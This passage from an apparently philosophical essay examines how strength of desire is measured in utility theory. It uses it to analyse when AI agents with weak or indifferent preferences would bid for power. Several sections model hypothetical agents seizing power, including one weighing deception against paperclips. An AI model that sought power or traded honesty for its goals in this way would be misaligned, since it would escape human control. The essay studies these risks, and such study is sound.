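In practice this probably offers little protection. Lamport describes the same problem in computer circuits. Engineers deal with it by allowing slightly more time, because the chance that a circuit still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time. Most decisions inside a digital computer also compare values that are clearly separate, so a program can distinguish a trillionth from zero as easily as one from zero.

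Rounding is a more practical limit. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so 1 + 10⁻²⁰ comes out as exactly 1. If *k* is 1 and the liking for benches is that small, rounding removes it. But if *k* is 0, the computer can store 10⁻²⁰, and the agent pursues benches as strongly as before. Relying on rounding for safety would therefore be unwise. Errors in estimating how many benches a plan will produce don't weaken the agent's pursuit of them either, because *ε* multiplies the errors along with everything else. Random noise of a fixed size in the agent's choices does smooth the jump, since utility differences much smaller than the noise hardly affect what the agent does.

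### Intelligence without desires

Tarsney gives constant utility functions probability zero on the grounds that a system with one has, in effect, no final goals and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that supports this. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set another price if its customers were different, but a rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A completely indifferent system is like the rock, unless it breaks ties based on consequences.

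A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition either, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if we rewired the heater to cool. But Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently for a different heater. An indifferent system could serve its designers' goals in the same way if they chose its tie-breaking rule with those goals in mind.

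Describing something as an expected utility maximizer means little, because any behaviour, including the rock's, maximizes a constant utility function. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a forum post, argues more generally that we can model all behaviour as maximizing expected utility, so neither the fit of such a model nor a system's intelligence shows that the system has goals.

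Gallow asks why an intelligent system such as Sia would need desires to play chess, manage someone's finances or direct air traffic. Most technology already performs tasks without having desires, except in a loose sense. Gallow considers this a fair worry about the case for AI catastrophe, but sets it aside and assumes that Sia has desires.

A constant utility function can't fully answer Gallow's question. If we asked an agent with this utility function for a chess move, making a move, resigning and reciting poetry would all have the same expected utility. A system without desires can therefore be useful only if something other than the value of outcomes determines what it does.

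Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design, compares it to a classifier, which doesn't act to bring about a preferred state of the world. The predictor's data and prior assumptions determine what it should answer, so it never has to choose between equally good answers. Bengio and colleagues call it disinterested because its developers would never train it on what happens after people use its predictions.

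The jump at zero seems less worrying for a predictor like this. An ideal maximizer acts on even the slightest leftover preference, but a small error in a predictor normally just makes a probability slightly wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one if such predictors are as rare as they argue and training behaves as they assume. The proof doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor or building it into a system that does pursue goals.

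### Indifference and the absence of a ranking

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. It may have no ranking of the two, which violates the completeness axiom. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses a consumer who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Another consumer might be unable to rank the two bundles. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both consumers, so the difference between the consumers lies in their preferences.

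We can tell the two consumers apart by slightly improving one of the bundles. Suppose we add an apple to the bundle of three apples and four oranges. An indifferent consumer who likes apples now prefers that bundle, because it is better than the original, which was exactly as good as the other bundle. A consumer with no ranking may prefer the improved bundle to the original and still be unable to rank it against the one with seven oranges.

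We can model the second consumer with two utility functions and a preference only where both agree. In the table, the indifferent consumer values an apple at 3 and an orange at 2. One of the second consumer's functions assigns 2 to an apple and 1 to an orange, and the other assigns 1 to an apple and 2 to an orange.

| Bundle | Indifferent consumer | No ranking: first function | No ranking: second function |
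|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 7 oranges | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 apples, 4 oranges | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 apples, 4 oranges | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The test does not work on a completely indifferent agent, because nothing counts as an improvement for it. But it does show why a tiny preference affects the two consumers so differently. Suppose the top row is the status quo and the second row is what an agent would get by taking power. One extra apple is enough to make the indifferent agent bid for power. The agent with no ranking doesn't form a preference until taking power would bring eight apples along with the four oranges.

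Until then, whether the agent takes power depends on a rule outside its preferences, as it does for a completely indifferent agent. If power would bring more apples and more oranges than the status quo, power scores higher on both of its utility functions, so the agent prefers it.

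## What makes one desire stronger than another within a single agent

People judge how strong a desire is by several signs, such as how intense it feels, how hard someone works to satisfy it and how long it lasts. A desire can be strong by one of these signs and weak by another, and a utility function records only some of them.

### Signs of a strong desire

In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) reviews the main philosophical accounts and argues that each captures one kind of strength but none captures them all.

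Some of the things people want most produce little feeling from day to day. This is a problem for the simplest account of strong desires, on which they are the ones that feel intense, although that account fits hunger and thirst. Burdman's wish to see his daughter again is among his strongest, yet it stays in the background while he writes, because he is confident that he will see her. If he came to doubt this, he would feel desperate, but he wouldn't want to see her any more than he does now. Smokers likewise report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon. A psychiatrist might feel her attraction to a patient more vividly than her wish to act rightly, but still want more to act rightly.

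David Hume drew a similar distinction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). For Hume, a passion is calm or violent depending on how much it agitates the mind, and weak or strong depending on how much it influences what the person does. A passion can be both calm and strong. Hume thought this was common once a passion had become a settled principle of action, because it then meets little resistance. Someone who has saved money every month for thirty years may feel little about it. An agent could pursue power in the same way, so we can infer little about what it will do from its lack of strong feeling.

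Other accounts treat desire as a kind of valuing. If wanting something means believing that it is good, a strong desire might be a firm belief that its object is good. But babies and animals want things, and they probably have no beliefs about what is good. A depressed person who feels unworthy may also strongly want bad things to happen to them. The reward theory of desire avoids both problems by locating the valuing in the brain's learning system. On this theory, a strong desire is one whose satisfaction acts as a large reward, which shapes what the organism learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out the strange consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being inclined to bring them about, as long as representations of sunny days drove its learning.

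According to the most popular account, when an agent believes it can satisfy either of two desires but not both, and all else is equal, the stronger desire is the one it is disposed to act on. The account has to appeal to dispositions rather than actual behaviour, because a man paralysed by lightning still wants some things more than others. But people have strong desires that don't dispose them to do anything. A mathematician may badly want a conjecture to be true, though nothing anyone does could make it true. Dispositions to act also vary when the desire apparently doesn't. A parent may be readier to help a child when wide awake than when sleepy, or when the benefit will come today rather than next month, without wanting the child's welfare any more or less.

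Burdman adds two kinds of strength that concern time. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives discouragement. Professional athletes go on wanting to win through years of strict diets, hard training and stress, while a craving for strawberries may be intense but gone by evening. Recurrence is how often a desire comes back to mind. A teenager who wants an electric guitar may think about it several times a day and plan how to pay for it. People with addictions can often resist any single craving, and much of their difficulty comes from how often the cravings return.

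### Which kinds of strength a utility function records

A utility function is closest to the action-based account, since both concern what an agent would choose when it can't have everything it wants. It can also cover the mathematician's desire, because it depends only on how the agent ranks outcomes and gambles, whether or not the agent can affect them. Feelings and beliefs about what is good affect the function only by influencing this ranking.

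How often a desire recurs plays no part in its strength for an ideal maximizer, which will choose the same way each time it faces the same choice, unless it is indifferent. A person whose self-control sometimes fails, however, has another chance to give in each time a craving returns.

A utility function also leaves out how long a desire lasts, because it describes an agent's preferences at one time. If the preferences change, we need a new function. Duration matters for power because large bids for power usually take a long time. An agent that cares about park benches for a single afternoon is unlikely to complete a ten-year plan to take over the city, however much it cares that afternoon, unless it can commit its later self to the plan. A short-lived desire can therefore be safer than a lasting one that is equally strong.

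### Wanting and preferring

Everyday talk about wanting can also mislead us about what an agent will choose. Philosophers often assume that to want something is to prefer it to the alternatives. Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, gives counterexamples in both directions:

- A kidnapper forces you to choose between shooting one of two people and letting both be shot. You prefer to shoot one, but you don't want to.
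- You are choosing between a pizzeria, a ramen shop and a hot dog stand. You want to go to the ramen shop, even though you would like the pizzeria more.

Phillips-Brown proposes that you want something if its expected value for you is high enough, and that the context of the conversation determines how high that is. What you want can therefore change while your preferences stay the same. If we are discussing where you would be happy to eat, the threshold might be the value of cooking at home, and you want both pizza and ramen. If a driver asks which way to turn, you want only your favourite option. If you are complaining that the town has no decent restaurants, you may want neither.

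Rescaling the utility function isn't a problem here as long as we set the threshold by naming an outcome, such as dinner at home. The new threshold is then the utility of dinner at home on the new scale.

On this view, an agent may want nothing and still seek power. In the earlier example, failure has utility 0 for the agent, the status quo 6 and success 10. If an outcome is good enough only when its utility is at least 20, the utility of a life the agent once had and can't get back, then the agent wants neither power nor the status quo. It still prefers power to the status quo, and will bid for it if the chance of success is above 60%. Phillips-Brown similarly describes a deeply depressed person who wants nothing yet prefers some things to others.

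### Do utility differences measure intensity?

Phillips-Brown assumes that the gap between two outcomes' utilities measures how much the agent prefers one to the other. Economists have debated this assumption since von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem.

The case for it rests on a simple calculation. Suppose someone likes hot chocolate best, then coffee, then tea, then herbal tea. We offer them an even chance of hot chocolate or herbal tea, or else an even chance of coffee or tea, and they choose the gamble with hot chocolate. Their utilities must then satisfy

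½*u*(hot chocolate) + ½*u*(herbal tea) > ½*u*(coffee) + ½*u*(tea)

and rearranging this gives

*u*(hot chocolate) − *u*(coffee) > *u*(tea) − *u*(herbal tea).

It is tempting to conclude that they prefer hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) endorse R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 objection that the utilities get their meaning from the axioms, which don't mention intensity. The choice might instead reflect an attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes risk might refuse the gamble with hot chocolate because they could end up with herbal tea, even if they care far more about the difference between hot chocolate and coffee than about the difference between tea and herbal tea.

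Baccelli and Mongin add that cubing the expected utility of every gamble keeps the gambles in the same order but turns equally spaced values such as 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 8 and 27. The cubed numbers fit the agent's preferences between gambles just as well. We use the original numbers because we have chosen to represent gambles by averages, so the spacing depends on that choice.

Several economists and statisticians made similar objections in the 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's "utility" was not the quantity that earlier economists had tried to measure. William Baumol called it "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", meaning that differences in it look like measurements of intensity, but it only ranks gambles. *Expected utility* (Quiggin 2002) notes that Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with the older idea of utility in situations without risk.

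### Measuring intensity without gambles

If gambles mix intensity with attitudes to risk, we could try to measure intensity without them. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start from comparisons of the form "I prefer *w* to *x* at least as much as I prefer *y* to *z*". They list axioms under which such comparisons determine a numerical function. In the version that later theorists settled on, this intensity function, *v*, satisfies

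*v*(*w*) − *v*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) − *v*(*z*)

whenever the person prefers *w* to *x* at least as much as *y* to *z*.

To find out which of a person's preferences are stronger, Suppes and Winet suggest giving the person a toaster and a waxer, then offering to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If the person would rather swap the toaster, the waffle iron is a bigger improvement on the toaster than the blender is on the waxer. This method doesn't involve probabilities, but it works only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on which others the person owns. Another method is to ask how much the person would pay for each swap.

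One of the original axioms treated a change from the toaster to the waffle iron as equal in size to the reverse change, so it didn't distinguish gains from losses. Later axiom systems, which Veronika Köbberling catalogued in 2006, do distinguish them. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choices between swaps can reveal intensity in a way that choices between gambles can't without further assumptions.

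An intensity function has no natural unit either. With enough outcomes to compare, it is unique except for rescaling, so it can show that one of a person's preferences is twice as intense as another, but not that either is intense in absolute terms. We would need something more to compare the intensities of two people's preferences.

Even the claim that one preference is twice as intense as another may be too precise. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, argues that people can compare intensities without being able to add them up. Suppose a parent ranks four schools A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The parent prefers A to B more than B to C, and B to C more than C to D. If intensities were differences between numbers, the parent would have to prefer A to C more than B to D, because both gaps include the step from B to C, and the step from A to B is larger than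 the step from C to D. A parent could prefer B to D more than A to C without seeming unreasonable, but no intensity function of the kind Suppes and Winet wanted fits those preferences. Gerasimou proposes a weaker model that ranks intensities without adding them.

### When utility and intensity agree

The two functions might still agree in practice. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, prove that utility and intensity are the same, apart from rescaling, if and only if they agree about midpoints. Whenever the agent is indifferent between *y* for certain and an even chance of *x* or *z*, the step from *x* to *y* must be exactly as large in intensity as the step from *y* to *z*. (The proof assumes that for every gamble there is some certain outcome that the agent finds exactly as good.)

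Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, gives a different condition. If two switches between plans would be equally big improvements however things turn out, they must also be equally big improvements when the agent doesn't know how things will turn out.

Most experiments that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between a person's utility function and intensity function. Participants attributed these differences to special features of risky choices. But in one study, two utility functions measured by different methods for the same person differed about as much as the person's utility and intensity functions did. Bouyssou and Vansnick therefore don't think the experiments settle the matter.

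Bouyssou and Vansnick also argue that a rational agent would have little reason for the utility function that represents its choices between gambles to differ from the function that measures the intensity of its preferences. People might say that they take gambles less often than their intensities suggest because they fear regret or disappointment, or dislike being exposed to risk, but the existing theories of these feelings all conflict with the axioms of expected utility. Someone who accepts the axioms and can compare the intensities of their preferences would need some other reason for the two functions to differ, and they know of none that anyone has clearly worked out. This is a reasonable challenge, though the axioms themselves allow the functions to differ.

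### Bids for power follow the utility function

We don't need to settle this dispute to predict whether an expected utility maximizer will bid for power. The table describes two agents with the same utilities but very different intensities. The eager agent's numbers come from an example by Bouyssou and Vansnick.

| | Utility (both agents) | Intensity (eager agent) | Intensity (contented agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
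| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break-even probability implied by the column | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

For the eager agent, going from the status quo to power is 19 times as big a step as going from failure to the status quo, while for the contented agent it is only one nineteenth as big. If we predicted their choices from these intensities, we would expect the eager agent to bid at almost any odds and the contented agent to bid only when success was nearly certain.

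Both agents bid for power whenever the chance of success is above 50%, because they maximize expected utility rather than expected intensity. Both keep the status quo at a 30% chance of success and bid at 70%, even though the contented agent would hardly be better off with power.

The contented agent is unusual because it takes risks that seem out of proportion to what it stands to gain. If Bouyssou and Vansnick are right, it would have trouble explaining why it takes them. Asking an agent, or watching which swaps it makes, may show that its desire for power is mild, but that isn't enough to rule this case out. We would also need to know how the agent handles risk.

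### Relative weight

A desire can also be weak because it counts for little against the agent's other desires. This is its relative weight, and it does affect how the agent chooses. Suppose an agent has a rule against deceiving people and also likes paperclips. Its utility function is

*u* = 0.99*R* + 0.01*C*

where *R* is 1 if the agent keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and *C* is the number of paperclips as a fraction of the most it could ever make. Keeping the rule counts for 99 times as much as going from no paperclips to the maximum. This is a ratio of utility differences, so it survives rescaling.

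Suppose the agent currently keeps the rule and makes a fifth of the possible paperclips, and that power would let it make all of them.

| Option | *R* | *C* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 1 | 0.2 | 0.992 |
| Gain power by deceiving people | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Gain power honestly | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The agent won't deceive anyone to gain power, even if it is certain to succeed. But it prefers gaining power honestly to keeping the status quo. The rule adds 0.99 to the utility of both these options, so the choice between them depends only on paperclips.

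In choices like this, the agent isn't even half-hearted about paperclips. As long as it keeps the rule, its utility is 0.99 + 0.01*C*, so it is as single-minded about paperclips as the agent with a tiny liking for park benches was about benches. For example, suppose that an honest bid might fail and leave it with no paperclips, for a utility of 0.99. Its break-even probability is

(0.992 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.2.

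An agent that cared only about paperclips would also bid at any chance above 20%. Reducing the weight on paperclips from 0.01 to 0.000001, and giving the rest to the rule, would not change this threshold.

The weight matters when a bid for power might break the rule. Suppose that a plan is certain to give the agent power but has a probability *q* of requiring deception. The agent gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from the extra paperclips and loses an expected 0.99*q* from breaking the rule. It goes ahead only if *q* is below 0.008/0.99, or about 0.8%. If the weight on paperclips were 0.001 and the weight on the rule 0.999, the limit would be about 0.08%. Giving a goal less weight therefore makes the agent accept less risk to its other goals when pursuing it, but the limit stays above zero as long as the goal has any weight.

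A goal with a small number in front of it can still have a large effect on what the agent chooses. The weights 0.99 and 0.01 are comparable here because *R* and *C* both run from 0 to 1. If *C* were the number of paperclips, each paperclip would add 0.01 to utility, and the agent would break its rule to make 100 more. How much a goal matters in a decision depends on its weight multiplied by how much the options differ on it.

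The weightier goal may also be a reason to seek power. The rule in the example concerns only the agent's own honesty. Suppose the agent instead wants nobody in its organization to deceive anyone, so that *R* is 1 only if nobody does. There is a 5% chance that somebody will, and with power the agent could reduce this to 1%. That would raise its expected utility by 0.99 × 0.04, or about 0.04, which is roughly five times what it gains from the paperclips. If the agent can gain power without deception, its concern for honesty is a stronger reason to do so than its liking for paperclips.

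## Comparing the strength of two agents' desires

Suppose Ira and Jill both prefer a brownie to ice cream. If we offer them gambles between the two desserts, each will pick whichever gamble gives the higher chance of a brownie. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, points out that they may make these same choices even if one prefers the brownie by a lot and the other only by a little.

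We can't tell whether Ira or Jill has the stronger preference by comparing their utility functions, because each function has its own arbitrary unit. It is like comparing price lists from two countries without knowing the exchange rate. Both lists may show that a coat costs three times as much as a hat, but we can't tell where coats are more expensive. Williams (2023) explains in *Affect, desire and interpretation* that we can pair any utility function that fits one person's choices with any function that fits the other's. Ira has the stronger preference in some of these pairs and Jill does in others, and their choices fit every pair equally well.

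The strength of a preference is the difference between two utilities, so comparing strengths across agents requires a common unit but not a common zero. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of utility differences from comparisons of utility levels, such as whether Ira at the beach has exactly as much utility as Jill in the mountains.

We can get a common unit by choosing a change that every agent welcomes and stipulating that it is worth the same to all of them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) develops a general theory of such units. Suppose that $0, $50 and $100 have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 for Ira, and 0, 0.9 and 1 for Jill. If we move one percentage point of probability from $0 to $100, each of them gains 0.01, so their scales already match when this change is the unit. If we move the point from $0 to $50 instead, Ira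 gains 0.005 and Jill gains 0.009. To make this change worth the same to both, we have to multiply Ira's utilities by 1.8, and Ira then wants the $100 (rather than nothing) 1.8 times as much as Jill does. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any such unit measures what people feel.

### Equal ranges

The best-known proposal is the zero-one rule, which gives every agent's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst outcome a utility of 0. People usually defend it as a fair way to treat different agents. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (Hausman, 1995) argues that the rule follows from what utility is.

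Hausman holds that a utility only measures how high an outcome stands in someone's ranking. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other. If Jill's bottom were lower than Ira's, she would rise by changing her preferences to match his while staying at the bottom, even though her preferences would be exactly as unsatisfied as before. The argument requires utilities to have upper and lower limits, because without them everyone is infinitely far from both the top and the bottom.

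One might reply that two people can have all their preferences satisfied even though one of them wanted everything more, just as a thimble and a bucket can both be full though the bucket holds more. Hausman would answer that this brings in some quantity other than the satisfaction of preferences. That seems right, but we are asking about that quantity when we ask whether Jill wants things less than Ira. Weintraub also argues, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, that Hausman's case for the rule fails.

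Hausman thinks the rule gives ethically unacceptable comparisons. For instance, it counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the best they can conceive. He concludes that we should stop identifying a person's welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences. In a forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one participant objects that the rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as much as a human's.

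If we apply the rule only to the options actually available, options that nobody would choose affect the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits this objection to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose Ira and Jill can go to the cinema or for a walk, and both prefer the cinema. The rule gives each of them a preference of strength 1. Then a third option becomes available, a night in a cold barn, which both like least. If the utilities of the cinema, the walk and the barn are 10, 9 and 0 for Ira, and 10, 9 and 8 for Jill, the strength of Ira's preference for the cinema over the walk drops to 0.1 and Jill's to 0.5, although neither has changed their mind about any of the options.

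Equalizing ranges also makes it impossible by definition for one agent to have milder desires overall than another, because every agent that isn't completely indifferent gets a range of exactly 1. A zealot gets the same range as an agent whose only desire is a liking for park benches, worth a trillionth of a unit. A completely indifferent agent can't be put on the scale, because rescaling would require dividing by its range, which is 0.

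We can still compare particular desires. If two agents both rank success in a bid for power as the best outcome and failure as the worst, then each agent's utility for the status quo on the zero-one scale is its break-even probability, the chance of success at which it is indifferent between bidding and not bidding. The agent that needs better odds before it bids therefore gains less from success, and in this sense it wants power less. But we can predict that agent's choice from its break-even probability without comparing it to another agent.

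### Equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose giving every utility function the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing a utility function by its standard deviation gives it a variance of 1.

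Suppose a film club will show one of four films. Ira likes only film A, while Jill likes A and C equally.

| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation | A over B, equal ranges | A over B, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ira | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 | 1 | 2.31 |
| Jill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |

Ira's utilities average 0.25. The squared distances from this average are 0.5625 for film A and 0.0625 for each of the others, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing Ira's preference for A over B by 0.433 gives 2.31. Jill's standard deviation is 0.5, so the same preference comes to 2.00.

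If Ira's and Jill's utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, they want A rather than B equally strongly. If they are scaled to have equal variance, Ira wants it about 15% more strongly. Ira cares about three of the six possible pairs of films (A against each of the others), while Jill cares about four (A and C each against B and D). Because Jill cares about more pairs, giving her the same variance as Ira makes her preference within each of those pairs weaker than his.

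Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mostly discuss a problem of the same form, in which someone is unsure which moral theory is true and must compare the stakes under each. They argue against equal ranges with an example. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible result is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Equal ranges makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the whole distance from worst to best on the utilitarian one. A few lives are almost nothing compared with that distance, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

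Equal ranges depends only on the highest and lowest utilities, so it favours a theory, or an agent, that assigns everything one of those two utilities over one that reserves them for rare cases. Equal variance reduces this advantage because it depends on all the utilities.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that equalizing the variance of agents' utilities gives each agent "equal say". They imagine that every agent starts out completely indifferent and can move its utilities the same distance from there. If we measure that distance in the ordinary geometric way, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we measure only the largest change to any one utility, equal distances mean equal ranges instead. They find the geometric measure more natural but admit that it isn't obviously correct. They also argue from voting that, under certain assumptions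 about our ignorance of the other votes, equal variance is the only rule on which a little extra weight for any agent improves the group's decision by the same expected amount, as that agent measures it.

Equal variance depends on how we count outcomes. If the film club counts a matinee and an evening showing of A separately, though nobody cares which it is, there are five outcomes, and Ira and Jill both prefer A to B by 2.04. With three showings of A, Ira's preference is 2.00 and Jill's is 2.12, so Jill now has the stronger preference. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would weight each option by how likely the decision-maker thought it was before seeing any evidence. People may disagree about those probabilities, so comparing two people requires choosing one set of probabilities for both.

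A more basic worry is that equal say concerns influence, not strength of desire. We might give Ira and Jill an equal say over the films because we think that is fair, even if we are sure that Ira cares much more. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* argues more generally that adding up normalized utilities distributes power over a decision, not welfare. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Equal variance, like equal ranges, also gives every agent that isn't completely indifferent the same overall spread of utilities.

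### Felt experience

Williams thinks that one agent can want things more than another, and that feelings account for the difference. In his main example, Bob and Bob* have nearly identical lives. Bob hates almost everything and goes running because it is the least bad option. Bob* loves almost everything and goes running because he loves it most. They make the same choices, so equal ranges puts running at the same level for both, but Williams finds it obvious that Bob* wants to run more.

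On his account, we can compare the strength of pleasant and unpleasant feelings between people. He also proposes that rationality requires a match between how good or bad someone feels about believing that something is so and how much they want it, or want to avoid it, for its own sake. The right account of a person's desires is the one that makes the person most rational overall, given their choices, evidence and feelings. Bob* feels much better about running than Bob does, so Bob* counts as having the stronger desire to run. By the same method, one agent's preferences could all turn out to be ten times as strong as another's, if their feelings differ in that way.

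The strength of a feeling doesn't always match the strength of a desire. Someone may be furious when a stranger jumps a queue and feel much less about climate change, yet spend years campaigning about climate change and never consider campaigning against queue-jumping. Williams replies that the queue-jumper produces a more agitated feeling, but not necessarily a much more unpleasant one, and that any remaining mismatch is a kind of irrationality. Burdman's quiet but strong wish to see his daughter is harder to treat as irrational. Williams can measure that wish by how Burdman would feel if he believed he would see her, rather than by how often it disturbs him.

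The nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons, whom Narens and Luce (1983) quote, saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds. Pruss doubts that we can put numbers on felt intensity at all. And if an agent has no feelings, a method that relies on feelings can't compare its desires with anyone's.

Bob and Bob* would make the same choices even if we could measure feelings perfectly. They would have the same break-even probability for the same bid for power, although Bob* would feel far better about succeeding.

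### Sums of utility and bargains

The common unit matters when someone has to weigh several agents' desires together. Suppose Ira and Jill share a plot of land and must agree on one of three plans for it. If they don't agree, each gets a utility of 0.

| Plan | Ira | Jill | Sum | Product | Sum, Jill × 0.1 | Product, Jill × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
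| Mixed garden | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Pond | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A planner who maximizes the sum of their utilities picks the mixed garden. If we divide Jill's utilities by ten, the planner picks the orchard, Ira's favourite. If we instead multiply them by ten, the sums are 18, 56 and 91, and the planner picks the pond, Jill's favourite. Whoever has the larger scale has more influence on the sum, so people have a reason to exaggerate. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) mentions this as one reason to normalize, since otherwise an agent could outweigh everybody else by reporting enormous utilities.

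The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of what rational bargainers would agree on, maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement. The solution is the mixed garden in every case, because dividing Jill's utilities by ten divides every product by ten and leaves their ranking unchanged. Jill therefore concedes nothing by having milder desires, if "milder" only means that her utilities are on a smaller scale.

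Caradonna and Raines show that maximizing a product of this kind also maximizes a sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and dividing Jill's utilities by ten lowers her logarithm by the same amount for every plan, so it doesn't change their ranking. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the Nash solution as a normalization that depends on the whole group. Here, we can divide each person's utilities by their gain from the mixed garden, which is 6 for Ira and 5 for Jill. The sums are then 1.53, 2 and 1.97, so the mixed garden wins again.

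*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that adding a constant to one agent's utilities never changes which option has the largest sum, but can change which has the largest product. The Nash solution deals with this by setting each agent's zero at the utility it would get without an agreement.

Jill would get less if she were easy to satisfy. Suppose the orchard, garden and pond have utilities 7, 8 and 9 for her, with no agreement still at 0. The products are now 56, 48 and 9, so the Nash solution is the orchard. Jill would now risk losing the orchard to get the pond only if the chance of success were above 7/9, whereas with her original utilities any chance above 1/9 would have been enough. She gets less because the ratios between her utility differences have changed.

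### Intensity and welfare

Intensity may matter a great deal for an agent's welfare even when it has no effect on the agent's choices. Suppose that we can measure the strength of different agents' desires in a common unit, and that satisfying a desire benefits an agent in proportion to the desire's strength, while frustrating it harms the agent by the same amount. Jill has ten desires of strength 1, all satisfied, so her welfare is 10. Ira has ten desires of strength 10, six satisfied and four frustrated, so his welfare is 60 − 40 = 20. Ira is better off, although Jill has everything she wants. Mild desires limit both how well and how badly a life can go. If all their desires were frustrated, Jill's welfare would be −10 and Ira's −100.

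On these assumptions, dividing the strength of all an agent's desires by a thousand would not change the odds at which it would bid for power, but it would benefit only a thousandth as much from succeeding. A planner who wanted to maximize total welfare would therefore have much less reason to let it succeed.

Many people will find it strange that Jill scores so low. Rossi's *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction* (2011) describes a standard view on which someone's preferences are satisfied to the degree that they prefer what actually happens to the alternatives. If that degree measures how strong the preference is, a person who only mildly prefers things as they are can never be very satisfied. Rossi rejects the standard view because it conflicts with a basic intuition about degrees of satisfaction.

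We could instead measure satisfaction as a share of what the agent wants, which is closer to Hausman's view. Jill would then be at 100% and Ira at 60%, regardless of the overall strength of their desires. But on this measure, a passionate person would benefit no more from having every wish satisfied than a mild person would.

Adding up satisfied desires also requires a zero point that separates lives that are good on balance from lives that are bad. Pruss points out that preferences don't determine one, since adding a constant to an agent's utilities can turn a negative total into a positive one without changing any preference. Pruss concludes that such a theory needs desires to be more than preferences. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also thinks that comparing people's welfare depends on distinguishing desires from preferences.

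Losing desires raises a further difficulty. If Ira stopped having his four frustrated desires, his total would rise from 20 to 60 and his share from 60% to 100%, even though he would have no more of what he wants than before. If he lost all ten desires, his total would be 0 and his share would be undefined (0/0). Van der Deijl and Brouwer doubt that any theory based on satisfying desires can deal plausibly with such cases, an objection Barrett (2022) discusses in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*.

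## Weak preferences in agents that choose noisily or stay close to a default

Dividing all of an ideal maximizer's utilities by ten does not change its choices, because everything that affects those choices shrinks by the same factor. The same division does change an agent's behaviour if its choices also depend on something that stays the same size, such as random noise or a habit. Such an agent's preferences are weak when they are small compared with the noise or the pull of the habit.

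### Choice noise

A standard model of noisy choice, the logit rule, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is the expected utility of A minus that of B, *T* is the noise level, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The agent chooses A half the time when the options tie, and almost always when *d* is much larger than *T*.

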